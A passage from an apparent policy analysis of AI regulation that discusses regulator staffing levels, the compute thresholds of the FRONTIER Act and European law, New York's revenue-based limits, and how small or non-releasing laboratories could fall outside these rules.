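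Regulators also need staff. According to the 2025 safety count, the European AI Office has 50 full-time-equivalent staff, Britain's AI Security Institute has 75, and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has only 10. An earlier draft of federal legislation would have given the American centre 100 million dollars a year. That would have been a very large increase, but only about half of 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

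### Whether the rules reach a small laboratory

Most of these rules target the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140 million. The richest neolabs could afford such a run, and the Act would cover them if they did one.

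A compute threshold would not cover a laboratory whose new technique needed little compute. If Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a brain-like system, a chip performing 10^14 operations a second would take about 32,000 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. Smaller advances also make the threshold less effective. If methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, below even the European threshold. The leading models would still be covered because their developers keep using more compute, but smaller companies could build equally dangerous systems outside the rules.

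Some laws also do little to regulate developers that train large models without releasing them. The main duties in New York's law apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, so it would fall below that limit however large a model it trained. European law depends mainly on whether a developer puts its model on the market, so regulators have little power over a laboratory that does not release its models.

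There is still a good case for these limits. A regulator with 50 staff cannot supervise thousands of start-ups, most of which will never build anything dangerous, and heavy paperwork would protect established companies from competition. The worst known incident also came from one of the largest developers. Lawmakers could cover small laboratories by basing duties on what a system can do instead of what it cost to train. But someone would have to test the system first, and a regulator may not know that a company with eleven employees has built anything worth testing.
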